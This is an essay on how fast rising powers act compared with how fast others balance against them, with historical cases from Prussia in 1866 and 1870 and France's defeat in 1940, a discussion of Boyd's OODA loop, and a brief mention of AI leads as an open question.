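# Speed of action versus speed of balancing responses to a rising power

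## Rising powers, balancing and the time each needs

States, firms and political factions sometimes become powerful quickly, and others often try to check them. The neighbors of an expanding state arm themselves or form an alliance. Competitors copy a leading firm's product while regulators take the firm to court. Political scientists have studied this behavior mostly among states, under the name "balance of power", and much of their debate has been about whether it happens reliably. They have given less attention to timing. Treistman (2017) notes in *The Preemptive Paradox* that theories of the balance of power don't specify how soon a coalition against a strong state should form. This is a serious gap, because a coalition that could have stopped an army's advance may be unable to dislodge the army a few months later.

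A *rising power* is any actor whose strength is growing fast relative to others. It can be a state, a firm, a faction, or an AI system together with the people who operate it. *Balancing* is what others do to check it. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, distinguish external balancing, in which states form alliances or cooperate substantially in other ways, from internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions. The distinction also applies fairly well to firms, since a competitor can join others in a complaint to the regulator or improve its own product.

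### The timing condition

*Consolidation* is the point after which other states are no longer willing to do what it would take to reverse a gain. An army that has just crossed a border has long supply lines and few fortifications. A year later it may have laid minefields, set up a local police force and introduced new schoolbooks, all of which make it harder to remove. The *window* is the time between the start of the move and consolidation.

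In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Fiammenghi argues that a state's chance of survival rises, falls and then rises again as its relative power grows. At first, more power makes a state safer because it attracts allies and deters enemies. Beyond what Fiammenghi calls the security threshold, more power makes the state less safe because allies drift away and neutral states join the other side. Beyond an "absolute security threshold", no possible coalition could beat the state, so the others give up and come to terms, and it becomes safer again.

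Brooks and Wohlforth, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), argue that the United States had passed such a point. Its share of all military spending by the major powers rose from 47 percent in 1991 to 66 percent in 2006, and no alliance formed against it. Their explanation is simply cost: the other powers could not afford to match American forces. (This was a judgment about the 2000s, before much of China's military growth. Consolidation means that others will not pay now, which is weaker than saying they never will.)

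The *response lag* runs from the start of the move to the moment a response takes effect, and it has four parts. Others must notice the move and work out what it is. They must agree on what to do, among themselves and at home. They must mobilize, which can mean raising troops, voting money or gathering evidence. Then the measure itself needs time to take effect, since a blockade changes little on its first day. A response is in time if

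noticing + agreeing + mobilizing + taking effect < time to consolidation.

Suppose a rising power needs ten months to consolidate a move. Other states take two months to notice it, five to agree on a response and three to mobilize, and their measures need two more to take effect. Their response therefore takes twelve months, two too many. Cutting mobilization time by a third would save only one month, leaving them a month late. With a *pre-committed response*, whose trigger and form are agreed in advance, they might save most of the five months of negotiation and respond in time.

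In real cases, the parts of the sum can overlap, as when a government starts to arm while still talking to possible allies, and the overlap counts only once. Early measures can also slow the rising power and so lengthen the window. Where the lag is longer than the window, the gain stands unless undoing it proves to require less sacrifice than others had thought, or something makes them willing to sacrifice more. Actors who understand this have a reason to hurry and to present others with a *fait accompli*, a gain taken quickly and without consent that others must either accept or try to undo.

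### Why balancing is slow

Noticing a threat is hard because it depends partly on what the rising state will do in the future. A rising state has reason to promise restraint whether or not it means harm, since it wants others to leave it alone. Even a sincere promise binds only the government that makes it. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), build formal models of this problem and conclude that all balancing comes from the rising state's inability to commit itself. If it could bind its future conduct, the two sides would strike a bargain and avoid the expense of balancing. More surprisingly, their models also show that uncertainty about the rising state's strength causes its potential opponents more trouble than uncertainty about its aims.

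A rising power can influence these doubts. Chan, in *Looking for Balance*, argues that resistance depends more on how a strong state uses its power than on how much it has, and contrasts Bismarck's Germany, which calmed its neighbors, with Napoleonic France, which alarmed them. Neighbors are also often preoccupied with another rival. When Prussia became a great power in the middle of the eighteenth century, Britain and France did nothing to stop it and went on balancing against each other. Treistman argues that established powers worry most about rivals who can hurt them today, so they may notice a newcomer and still give it low priority because it cannot yet do much.

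States that recognize a threat can still gain by waiting, because balancing requires money and concessions now to prevent a loss that may never come. Savic and Shirkey find that states are more likely to put balancing off than to pass the job to someone else. This goes against a common reading of the 1930s, in which Britain and France failed to balance against Germany because each left the work to others. A state that hopes someone else will act may change its mind when nobody does, but if it is waiting because it expects to know more in a year, it can have the same reason to wait again when that year is over.

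States still often leave balancing to others. If a coalition stops a would-be hegemon (a state that could dominate all the others), every threatened state benefits, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to hold back and let the others act. The temptation is stronger for distant states, which are in less danger and have to move their forces further. States that do join must still settle who leads, how much each contributes, and which strategy to follow. Brooks and Wohlforth treat NATO as an exception that benefited from unusual conditions. Its opponent was competitive mainly in land forces, and its leader, the United States, could settle disputes and bear the burden of free-riding by its allies.

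Some states side with a rising power instead of balancing against it, out of fear or for a share of the gains. Political scientists call this "bandwagoning." A rising power can encourage it by offering territory or a favorable treaty to one potential opponent at a time. It does not have to win over all of them, because each one it wins over leaves the others with more of the burden of balancing and more reason to seek their own deals.

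Division at home can also keep a state from balancing effectively. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) uses "underbalancing" for cases in which states fail to recognize a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react feebly. Fragmented states, whose leaders have to worry about domestic politics, are the most prone to it. The book version of *Unanswered Threats* bases the theory on four domestic conditions: whether elites agree about the threat, how cohesive the elites are, how cohesive the society is, and how vulnerable the government is. Feeble reactions are the most typical form of underbalancing, according to the book's definition as quoted in a review by Resnick (2007). This matters for the timing condition because a half-measure can look like a response in the historical record and yet never take effect.

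Domestic resistance also slows mobilization after leaders have decided to act. To match a stronger rival, a state may have to copy how that rival taxes, recruits or governs, and any such reform hurts influential people, who will fight it. The monarchies that tried to contain revolutionary and Napoleonic France met this resistance when they began imitating French methods. Schweller, whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote, regards such domestic obstacles as the main reason states have rarely balanced efficiently and on time.

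Kaufman and colleagues conclude that because rivals have so many reasons to hold back, one state may gain enough power to dominate before they combine.

### How often balancing has failed

Most balance-of-power theorists have held that no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the other leading states act against any state that seems likely to do so. They developed this view mainly from the history of modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested it on eight other international systems over some 2,000 years. The volume that Kaufman and colleagues edited in the same year covers Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas, and East Asia up to 1900. They count a system as hierarchical if one state achieves political and military domination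 over most of it. In their cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Brooks and Wohlforth, summing up the study, report that free-riding helped cause balancing to fail throughout, even in the cases where the theory made success most likely.

The finding is strong evidence against the idea that balance is the natural state of things, but it does not supply a failure rate that applies to modern firms or governments. Ancient empires grew by taking farmland, which made them richer and better able to take more, and few modern actors can grow in quite that way. Some of these rises were also slow. The chapter on Assyria covers three centuries, from 900 to 600 BCE, so its neighbors had generations to form an alliance. If they still failed, slow armies can hardly have been the main problem. They probably took too long to agree, and that kind of delay can last longer than almost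 any period in which balancing would still work.

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, however, argues that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest in three old systems of three great powers each: one in the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two in East Asia in the third and sixth centuries AD. Perhaps agreement is easier when only two states have to reach it and neither can leave the balancing to another.

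Fiammenghi defends balance-of-power theory by arguing that its critics should ask whether the leading state ends up less secure, rather than count how many states balance and how many bandwagon. Many states sided with France during the Napoleonic Wars, but what Denmark or Saxony did hardly mattered. Austria fought France almost alone in 1809, Russia carried most of the burden of the campaign on its own soil, and France's large opponents repeatedly put its security at risk. On this view, balancing can work even when most states bandwagon, provided that a few strong states are willing to bear the burden.

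That is a fair point about method, and it would rescue some cases that a simple count would treat as failures, but it helps less with systems that one state took over. Fiammenghi accepts that balancing can fail, because a would-be hegemon may defeat the states that oppose it or rise too quickly for them to oppose it effectively. The theory therefore describes what happens as a state rises toward the absolute threshold, but does not guarantee that the state will stop short of it. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books and similarly concluded that a weak version of the theory might survive the evidence but the strong versions could not. In the weak version, strong states tend to provoke resistance, and whether it works depends partly on how fast they rose.

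### Growth rates and the price of delay

The same delay can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how fast the two sides are growing. Suppose an actor and a rival start at equal strength. The actor doubles its strength every 6 months, the rival doubles every 12, and the rival needs 24 months to respond. By then the actor has grown to 16 times its starting strength and the rival to 4 times, so the actor is four times as strong as the rival. More generally, if the lag is L and the doubling times are a for the actor and r for the rival, the ratio of their strengths at the end of the lag is 2 to the power of (L/a − L/r).

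| Response lag | Actor's strength | Rival's strength | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 months | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 months | 64 | 8 | 8 |

If both sides grow more slowly, with the actor doubling every 10 years and the rival every 20, the actor still grows at twice the rival's rate, but a 24-month lag leaves a gap of only about 7 percent. That delay would do the rival little harm.

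Four equally strong rivals could match an actor four times as strong as each of them if they pooled everything they had. After 36 months it would take eight such rivals, and eight parties generally need longer to agree than four, so delay leads to further delay.

The outcome also depends on what triggers balancing. Treistman cites a study of European history by Jack Levy and William Thompson, who found that balancing became more likely once one state held a third or more of the system's military capabilities. If an actor that has just reached a third grows at the rates in the table, and everyone else combined grows at the rival's rate, it will hold half of the total after 12 months and two-thirds after 24. A coalition that started forming at the one-third mark and took two years would face an opponent twice as strong as all its members combined.

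These calculations are idealized, since strength is not a single number, no actor's strength doubles at a constant rate forever, and a large lead in resources does not by itself give control over others. But they show why people who disagree about growth rates will also disagree about whether a given response is fast enough, and these disagreements are greatest over AI. Some expect rival developers, governments and courts to check any company or state that takes the lead in AI, much as others have checked strong states and firms before. Others expect those responses to come too late, and fear what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

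## Prussia in 1866: a war that ended before France could act

Until 1866 Germany was a loose league of thirty-nine states, the German Confederation, in which Austria and Prussia competed for leadership. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's prime minister, wanted control of the northern states and was ready to fight Austria for it. The Austro-Prussian War, also called the Seven Weeks' War, gave him that control and shut Austria out of German affairs. France had much to lose from a strong Prussia on its border, but its emperor, Napoleon III, sent no army to the Rhine during the war.

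| Date in 1866 | Days since outbreak | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 June | 0 | At midnight Prussian troops enter Hanover, Saxony and Hesse-Kassel |
| 3 July | 18 | Prussia beats the main Austrian army at Königgrätz (Sadowa), in Bohemia |
| 5 July | 20 | France announces its mediation; its ministers debate mobilizing |
| 14 July | 29 | Bismarck gets his first definite news of what Napoleon wants |
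| 26 July | 41 | Austria and Prussia sign preliminary peace terms at Nikolsburg |
| 5 August | 51 | France demands German territory as compensation |
| 23 August | 69 | Austria and Prussia sign the Peace of Prague |

### Eighteen days to Königgrätz

Much of Prussia's speed came from work its officers had done in peacetime. Helmuth von Moltke's general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned campaigns, had prepared timetables for moving the army by rail, so little was left to decide when the king ordered mobilization in May. Moltke sent three armies along five railways to attack through Bohemia, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Austria had only one main line running north to the same area. It needed longer to mobilize, so it had to start earlier.

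The 18 days in the table understate the time Prussia needed, because its army spent weeks assembling in plain sight before the first shot. The British ambassador, Lord Augustus Loftus, wrote that the air in Berlin already smelled of gunpowder when he arrived in February (*Bismarck’s Diplomatic and Military Gamble through British Eyes (February–August 1866)*, German History in Documents and Images). Other governments had months of warning that a war was likely, but hardly anyone expected Prussia to win so fast.

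Moltke's method of bringing separate armies together on the battlefield was fast but risky, and with slightly worse luck the war might have lasted long enough for France to affect the outcome. Reading Hall's text of James Headlam's biography *Bismarck and the Foundation of the German Empire* describes how the first Prussian attack at Königgrätz stalled under Austrian artillery while the crown prince's army was still miles away. That army came into action only after two in the afternoon, and Headlam thinks the Prussians would have lost if it had come much later.

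### Why France was late

France noticed the Austrian defeat almost immediately. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the British government had telegrams confirming the defeat by 5 July. On the same day the *Moniteur*, the French government's newspaper, announced that Austria had ceded Venetia to Napoleon and accepted his mediation. The Spectator reprinted the notice that week.

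Napoleon's ministers met at the palace of Saint-Cloud to decide how to back the mediation. The foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, wanted an army on the Rhine. The interior minister, the marquis de La Valette, opposed it. Napoleon at first leaned towards mobilizing, then dropped the idea.

The French army was in a poor state for a campaign. Wawro (2004) explains in *The Franco-Prussian War* that Napoleon had expected Austria and Prussia to fight through the autumn and winter and into 1867. He had bought no supplies for a campaign in 1866. He had 63,000 combat troops in Algeria, 28,000 in Mexico, 8,000 in Rome and 2,000 in Indochina, about as many in total as he had ready for war at home. Prussia's army was three times larger than the home force.

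Waiting made sense if the war would be long. Napoleon could let the two German powers wear each other down, then step in as arbiter and demand compensation. He had boasted in a speech at Auxerre that he would use the war to enlarge France. But his plan required an army only at the end of the war, which came in July, sooner than he had expected.

It is less clear that the French army's condition settled the matter. Most of Prussia's troops were in Bohemia and its western provinces were almost undefended, so Bismarck concluded that he could not refuse French mediation, however poorly prepared France might be. Loftus wrote on 4 August, after the preliminary peace, that Prussia still could not risk a war with France. A modest French force on the Rhine in the second week of July might have changed the terms. France had 21 days between the Saint-Cloud debate and Nikolsburg, a reasonable time to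 make a credible threat even if it was short for mobilizing an army.

Napoleon spent the first nine of those days making up his mind. His advisers told him that he lacked the troops, his cousin Prince Napoleon warned him against undoing his life's work, and Italy refused to desert Prussia, its ally in the war. The Spectator, writing on 14 July, doubted that France would fight, partly because a French attack might unite the Germans and partly because French soldiers were in awe of the Prussian breech-loading rifle. Napoleon was also ill and in severe pain. He finally apologized to the Prussian ambassador, Count Goltz, for interfering, and recommended Prussia's terms to Austria.

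Drouyn de Lhuys still wanted compensation for France. On 21 July he pressed the emperor to ask for it, and took the reply "Leave me in peace" as consent. The French ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, brought the claim to Bismarck on 26 July, just as Bismarck was leaving for the final session at Nikolsburg. His despatch proposed to discuss compensation once Napoleon had finished mediating. Headlam calls this madness, with some justice, since France would lose its only means of pressure as soon as Austria made peace. France formally demanded the Palatinate and Mainz on 5 August, 33 days after Königgrätz and ten days after Nikolsburg. Bismarck answered that the demand would mean war, and Napoleon withdrew it.

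### Stopping early as a way to consolidate

Bismarck meanwhile tried to speed up the settlement. He had the king accept French mediation in principle, which required no concession, but refuse to stop fighting until Prussia and Austria had agreed on the outline of a peace. The army kept marching towards Vienna. Bismarck also privately offered the Austrians very mild terms on condition that France had no part in the settlement.

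Under these terms Austria lost Venetia but no other territory. South Germany stayed outside Prussia's new confederation, and Saxony, Austria's most active ally, survived. Bismarck took the land he wanted from smaller states, annexing Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau, Frankfurt and the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, with about four million people. He told his wife that his part was "pouring water into the foaming wine" and reminding people that Prussia had three neighbors.

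Each extra demand on Austria would have delayed peace and given Napoleon time he lacked. Bismarck feared a European congress even more than a French attack, because at a congress the other powers could have revised the terms together. The tsar had already proposed one. The talks at Nikolsburg took three days, and Bismarck pushed through ratification two days after the signing, having just heard that Russia was formally requesting a congress.

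Moderation also made the result harder to undo, because states that lost little had little reason to fight again. King Wilhelm I wanted to annex parts of Hanover, Saxony and Bavaria and leave their rulers in place. Bismarck thought this was the worst arrangement because it would leave resentful princes still governing. He preferred either to annex a state completely or to treat it leniently.

France's late claim to German land was meant to offset Prussia's power, but in August Bismarck used it to win over the southern states. He first threatened Bavaria with large annexations. Then he told its minister that Napoleon had asked for Bavarian land and that Prussia had refused, and offered an alliance instead. By the end of the month all four southern states had secretly agreed to put their armies under Prussian command if Prussia was attacked.

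Historians have disagreed about how much fear of France shaped the terms. Heinrich von Sybel held that Bismarck wanted all of Germany and settled for the north because France would accept it. Headlam thinks Bismarck had wanted only the north from the start, doubting that Prussia could absorb the Catholic south, and used the danger from France mainly to persuade the king. Headlam's version fits Bismarck's letter to Goltz of 9 July, in which Bismarck argued that leaving out the south would make the new union firmer. On either account, Prussia could secure the north faster than it could secure all of Germany.

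### Did the other powers see a threat?

A rival explanation is that most of Europe did not think Prussia needed stopping. If so, a slower war would have ended in much the same way.

Britain would probably have stayed out of the war even if the fighting had lasted another six months. In March the foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, had warned that Europe would resent a grievous injury to Austria, but his government fell in June. Loftus told the new foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, that England had nothing to fear from a stronger Prussia, which was Protestant and would act as a moderator in Europe. On 17 July, Stanley told the Commons that a Berlin newspaper's report that Britain would not let Prussia take any part of Hanover was "absolutely without foundation", according to Hansard. He later said that the government did not even wish to offer unsolicited advice, according to The Spectator.

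The war of 1864 also counts against speed as a general explanation. Prussia and Austria took Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in a war that lasted months, with an international conference in the middle. The other powers had time to combine and did not. Goddard (2008) argues in *When Right Makes Might* that they held back because Prussia justified itself by appealing to rules that each of them accepted, which made it look restrained and left them with poor grounds for objecting.

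Russia's attitude was more mixed. Tsar Alexander II wanted a congress, and he objected to Prussia's removal of old dynasties more than to the size of its gains. Bismarck sent a general to St Petersburg with a threat to stir up revolution and a promise to help Russia escape the treaty that had ended the Crimean War. The tsar still objected but took no action.

France fits the rival explanation only up to the battle of Königgrätz on 3 July. Napoleon had long regarded Bismarck as a protégé, and Prussia and Austria looked evenly matched. After the battle, many in Paris were alarmed. Adolphe Thiers, a leading member of the opposition and usually a moderate, wanted to declare war on Prussia at once, and Empress Eugénie told the Prussian ambassador that she might go to sleep French and wake up Prussian. The French saw the threat only after Prussia had won, and they then had three weeks to respond.

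Speed mattered most for France, the one power close enough and alarmed enough to intervene. Even so, a longer war might only have led to a bargain. Napoleon sympathized with national movements, had no great wish to restore Austria, and told Goltz that a few square miles of territory would be of no use to him. With an army on the Rhine, he might have gained Luxembourg or part of the left bank, but he seems less likely to have restored the old Confederation.

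### The war of 1870

France quickly began to rearm. Theatrum Belli's *Été 1870, une défaite militaire à l’image de la France* notes that it adopted the Chassepot, a modern breech-loading rifle, on 30 August 1866, 58 days after Königgrätz. Enlarging the army was harder because the legislature weakened Napoleon's plan for wider military service. Meanwhile, Prussia was growing faster. Wawro finds that its infantry rose from 70 regiments to 105 with the annexations and amalgamations of 1866, and that most of the new forces had Prussian drill and weapons by 1867. The North German Confederation had 30 million people to France's 38 million, whereas Prussia in 1860 had less than half of France's population.

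France went to war with Prussia in July 1870, just over four years after Königgrätz, and fought alone. The southern German states joined Prussia under the treaties of 1866. Britain had little sympathy for France because Bismarck published a draft treaty from the negotiations of August 1866, in Benedetti's handwriting, under which Prussia would help France take Belgium. Wawro argues that France's open desire for territory had made it look more dangerous than Prussia.

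Austria was France's most likely ally. The minutes of its ministerial council of 18 July 1870 are in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 18. Juli 1870*. The obstacles to Austria joining the war were partly political. Count Potocki, the Austrian prime minister, expected Russia to occupy Galicia as soon as the war went badly for Prussia, and the government needed parliamentary bodies to vote the money for arming. Public opinion in the German-speaking provinces favored staying out.

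But the ministers also repeated Napoleon's mistake of 1866 by expecting a long war. Count Beust, the chancellor, expected it to last long enough for Austria to take up a position. Count Andrássy, the Hungarian prime minister, thought that even a victorious Prussia could not win quickly. Archduke Albrecht complained that the discussion had ignored timing. He estimated that full readiness would take at least 40 days: eight for the men to gather in their districts, fourteen more to reach their regiments, and the rest for deployment.

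If the Austrian emperor had given the order that day, his army would have been ready on 27 August. By then the Prussians had trapped one of France's two main armies in Metz. They destroyed the other at Sedan on 1 September and captured Napoleon with it. Albrecht had predicted a decisive battle at the beginning of September, though he thought the French would be on the Saxon frontier by then. Austria stayed neutral. Prussia's neighbors had four years' warning but formed no coalition before the war, which then moved too fast for them to form one after seeing how it went.

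### The alliance of the 1890s

Bismarck imposed harsher terms on France than he had on Austria at Nikolsburg. The new German Empire took Alsace and part of Lorraine, and France remained hostile. Austria, which had lost little land to Prussia, became Germany's ally in 1879. France now needed a partner, and Bismarck spent much of his remaining career trying to deny it one. Mitchell (2023) quotes his remark that the "nightmare of coalitions" was an entirely justified worry for a German minister and might last forever.

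Bismarck kept Russia tied to Germany by treaty, but after his dismissal in 1890 his successors let the last of these treaties lapse. France and Russia drafted a military convention in 1892, and it came into force in January 1894, more than 27 years after Königgrätz and 23 after the founding of the empire. It committed both countries to mobilize at once if Germany did, without consulting each other first. The convention made another isolated war like those of 1866 and 1870 much less likely, but it did not require Germany to give anything back, and Alsace and Lorraine stayed German until 1918.

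## Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and the theory of decision cycles

France fought Prussia in 1870 without a great-power ally. When Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, France and Britain had already been at war with it for eight months, and Belgium and the Netherlands joined them that morning. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, counts 151 Allied divisions against 135 German ones, and judges the two sides roughly equal except in the air, where Germany was stronger. France signed an armistice 43 days after the attack. Unlike in 1870, a coalition had formed before the attack, and its most damaging delays came afterwards, inside its armies.

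John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, later used the campaign as an example in his theory about such delays. Military writers now apply the theory to AI.

### Boyd's loop

Boyd left the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975 and spent years working on a set of briefings. Air University Press published the slides in 2018 as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. He divided the decision cycle, known as the "OODA loop", into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft bank (observe), works out what it is about to do (orient), picks a maneuver (decide) and flies it (act). By then the enemy has moved, so the pilot starts again.

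The idea came from the question of why American F-86 fighters consistently beat MiG-15s in the Korean War. Differences in weapons, speed, maneuverability and training were not enough to explain it, according to INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research. Boyd concluded that a fighter needed "fast transients", the ability to switch quickly from one maneuver to another. If a pilot can gain and lose energy (speed and height) faster than an opponent, the pilot can make the opponent overshoot or can stay inside the opponent's turn.

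Boyd then extended this to armies. He argued that, to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get "inside" the adversary's loop. This means changing the situation again before the opponent has finished responding to the last change, so that the opponent keeps acting on an outdated picture. Boyd wanted commanders to shorten their own cycle and lengthen the enemy's, for instance by deceiving enemy scouts or disrupting communications. He also admired the German army's mission-type orders, in which a commander sets the aim and lets subordinates choose the means, so that they lose no time asking for permission.

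Orientation matters most in Boyd's scheme because it affects the other three steps. It includes everything people use to make sense of what they see, such as training, habits, past experience and beliefs about the opponent. These influence which signals they notice and which options occur to them. If an army is wrong about where the enemy is going, faster decisions will only send its troops to the wrong place sooner. Boyd read anthropology as well as military history to learn what an adversary valued and feared.

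### An order four moves old

Suppose an attacker changes the situation every 12 hours, first by crossing a river, then by breaking out of the bridgehead, and so on. The defender needs 48 hours to get from a first report to troops acting on an order. By the time those troops act, the attacker has moved four times since the report on which the order was based.

If the defender's lag is L hours and the attacker moves once every T hours, the defender's orders are L/T moves out of date. Against an attacker who moves every 12 hours, cutting the lag from 48 hours to 24 reduces the gap from four moves to two. If the attacker then speeds up to one move every 6 hours, the gap returns to four. The attacker can also widen the gap without moving faster, by bombing telephone lines so that orders take longer to arrive.

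Some orders stay useful longer than others. An order to hold a crossroads may still make sense after the attacker has moved four times, but an order to attack a bridgehead is little use once the tanks have left it. Delegation also helps a great deal, because a local commander who can respond within 6 hours, without asking headquarters, is only half a move behind an attacker who moves every 12 hours.

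### Sedan, 13 to 15 May

One German army group attacked the Netherlands and northern Belgium while most of the German tanks drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest farther south. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, expected the main attack in central Belgium and sent his best troops there. On the afternoon of 13 May, German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan, south of those troops and behind them.

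French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", in which senior officers coordinated infantry and artillery from command posts in the rear. German generals were often at the front. General Charles Huntziger, who commanded the French Second Army, was about 45 km behind the front, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*. French communications were also poor. Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* reports that the army spent 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. Gamelin's command post had no radio, so orders went out by messenger or personal visit, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan*.

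Historians have reconstructed many of the resulting delays almost hour by hour.

| French response | Start | What followed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report of a second crossing, at Houx | Germans cross before midnight, 12 May | Corps commander hears at 7 a.m., 13 May | Over 7 hours |
| 3rd Armored Division moves 60 km towards the front | Order at 4 p.m., 12 May | Last units arrive at 6 a.m., 14 May | 38 hours |
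| General Lafontaine's counterattack | Troops available at 7 p.m., 13 May | Lafontaine gives the order about 4 a.m., 14 May | 9 hours |
| General Flavigny's counterattack | Flavigny demands it at 5 a.m., 14 May | Troops ready at 5:30 p.m. | 12.5 hours |
| Flavigny's second attempt | High command demands it at 7:15 a.m., 15 May | Flavigny cancels at 6:15 p.m. | 11 hours |

Lafontaine had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks. He hesitated to send them in without careful preparation, and retreating soldiers blocked the roads. Weapons and Warfare recounts that his tanks did well at first when they attacked at dawn, but the Germans had spent the night bringing their own tanks across the river, and enough of these soon arrived to destroy most of the French ones.

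Flavigny had a much stronger force of about 300 tanks. Refueling and passing on orders took up most of his time. General Brocard of the 3rd Armored Division said he needed 5 to 6 hours to refuel, 2 to 3 to reach the starting line, and 2 to 3 more to refuel again. The order did not reach his headquarters until at least 8 a.m., and he was still passing it on to his units at 1 p.m.

These delays happened to bring the French to the right place at almost the best possible time. Two of the three German tank divisions had turned west, and the third had not yet come up to replace them. One German tank brigade reported having no ammunition or fuel. Weapons and Warfare's *Second Army Attempts an Operational Counterattack* finds that essentially only one infantry regiment protected the bridgehead from the south, and that it could not have stopped Flavigny.

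Flavigny called off the attack anyway. Fleeing soldiers had told him of hundreds or even thousands of German tanks, and after the day's breakdowns he had lost confidence in his own. He then scattered his tanks along 20 km of front to block the roads, and spent much of the next day trying to collect them. Two tank companies did not hear that he had canceled the second attack and attacked alone. German shells bounced off most of their tanks, and the companies withdrew after losing two.

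The afternoon of 14 May therefore fits Boyd's point about orientation better than a simple explanation based on speed. The French were late but still had a good chance, which they gave up because they misjudged what was in front of them.

### The Channel and the armistice

Senior commanders also misread where the Germans were going. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the northeastern front, first assumed that they would turn southeast, behind the Maginot Line of border fortifications. His countermeasures left almost no troops in their path when they went west. French officers expected any breakthrough to stall, as breakthroughs had in the First World War. General Heinz Guderian's tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May, a week after the crossing, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

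Those armies could still have tried to break through the German corridor while other French troops attacked it from the south. Gamelin proposed such an attack on 19 May and was dismissed the same day. His successor, Maxime Weygand, suspended the plan, flew north to consult the commanders there, and issued a similar one on 22 May. British tanks had alarmed the Germans by attacking near Arras on 21 May, but they were too few to cut the corridor. The joint attack never took place. British and French ships evacuated about 338,000 troops from Dunkirk, Germany attacked southwards on 5 June, and France signed the armistice at Compiègne on 22 June.

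The historian Marc Bloch, who served as a staff officer in the campaign, wrote that the metronome at headquarters "was always set at too slow a beat." *Strange defeat* (2022), an essay on his memoir, points out that he thought the fighting troops adjusted no better. A reviewer of the memoir in The Spectator (1949) remembered a young officer showing off guns that could travel at 40 km an hour over any country. When the reviewer asked how many generals could think at that speed, the officer said the army would be lucky to find one "who thinks at five."

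### Luck and a bad plan

Some historians doubt that Germany won because it had a superior system of fast warfare. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in 1995 as the official German history of the campaign, Karl-Heinz Frieser (2013) argues that the victory was far from inevitable. He describes the "blitzkrieg" of 1940 as largely improvised and says it succeeded with a good deal of luck.

The record of German planning supports him. Rothbrust (1988), in *The Cut of the Scythe*, notes that the army had no plan for an offensive in the west in September 1939. When Hitler demanded one for late October, the high command stalled. The army settled on the Ardennes plan only in February 1940. Even the decision to drive west from Sedan at once was partly Guderian's. His superior, General Kleist, at first thought it too risky because it exposed the German flank.

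But the Germans had prepared to move fast, even though they had not spent long preparing this campaign. Guderian had made sure that German tanks carried radios, and Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* cites this as proof that the result was more than an accident. Rothbrust gives most of the credit to a highly trained officer corps. Improvisation by subordinates is also what Boyd admired in mission-type orders. Still, if Flavigny had attacked on 14 May, military colleges might now teach Guderian's turn to the west as an example of recklessness.

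According to Shuster, the decisive failure came before the fighting started. Gamelin was preoccupied with the number of divisions on each side, and in March 1940 he extended his planned advance to Breda, in the Netherlands, to add ten Dutch divisions to the Allied line. He assigned this advance to the French Seventh Army, much of which he had earlier planned to keep in reserve near Reims. Georges objected that the change took away his reserves. When the Germans crossed the Meuse, some of the best French troops were 240 km to the north, and the Germans quickly overran the Dutch.

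French troops fought well where Gamelin had expected a battle. They held off German tanks at Gembloux, in central Belgium, on 14 and 15 May. The historian Jeffery Gunsburg, quoted in Intersec (2024), considers this a fairer test of the French army than Sedan. If the army could stop tanks when it was in the right place, outdated tactics cannot fully explain its defeat.

Shuster's argument is strong, but speed still mattered. General Joseph Joffre, the French commander in 1914, made an equally disastrous mistake about where the Germans would attack, but he had time to correct it because they advanced mostly on foot. Gamelin had only a week between the crossing of the Meuse and the German arrival at the coast. His deployment had created the hole in the line, and the Germans moved too fast for him to fill it.

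### The dispute over Boyd's theory

Critics also find Boyd's theory vague and hard to test, with some reason, since he published almost nothing and kept changing his slides. Grant Hammond, who edited the *Discourse*, has seen 19 versions of it. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's work, he was using the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s, but he still described the loop as a simple sequence in 1989 and sketched a fuller version only in the 1990s.

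The 1940 campaign cannot be an independent test of Boyd's theory, because he used it to build the theory. Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010) lists it, with the F-86 and the Israeli hostage rescue at Entebbe in 1976, among the cases in which Boyd first noticed a common pattern. It is also easy to say after a battle that the winner was inside the loser's decision cycle.

Boyd's defenders reply that most critics address a simplified version of his theory. In the foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), Hammond complains that people treat the loop as a recipe for winning by going faster. Boyd also wanted variety, harmony and initiative, and cared about morale and trust as well as movement. Ian Brown adds that many authors attribute claims to Boyd on thin evidence, and prints transcripts of Boyd's talks so that readers can check the claims.

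A contributor to Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes how a decision cycle can work against the people using it. If their orientation distorts what they observe, each new observation seems to confirm the original mistake. The contributor calls this "incestuous amplification" and sees it in targeting decisions in drone warfare.

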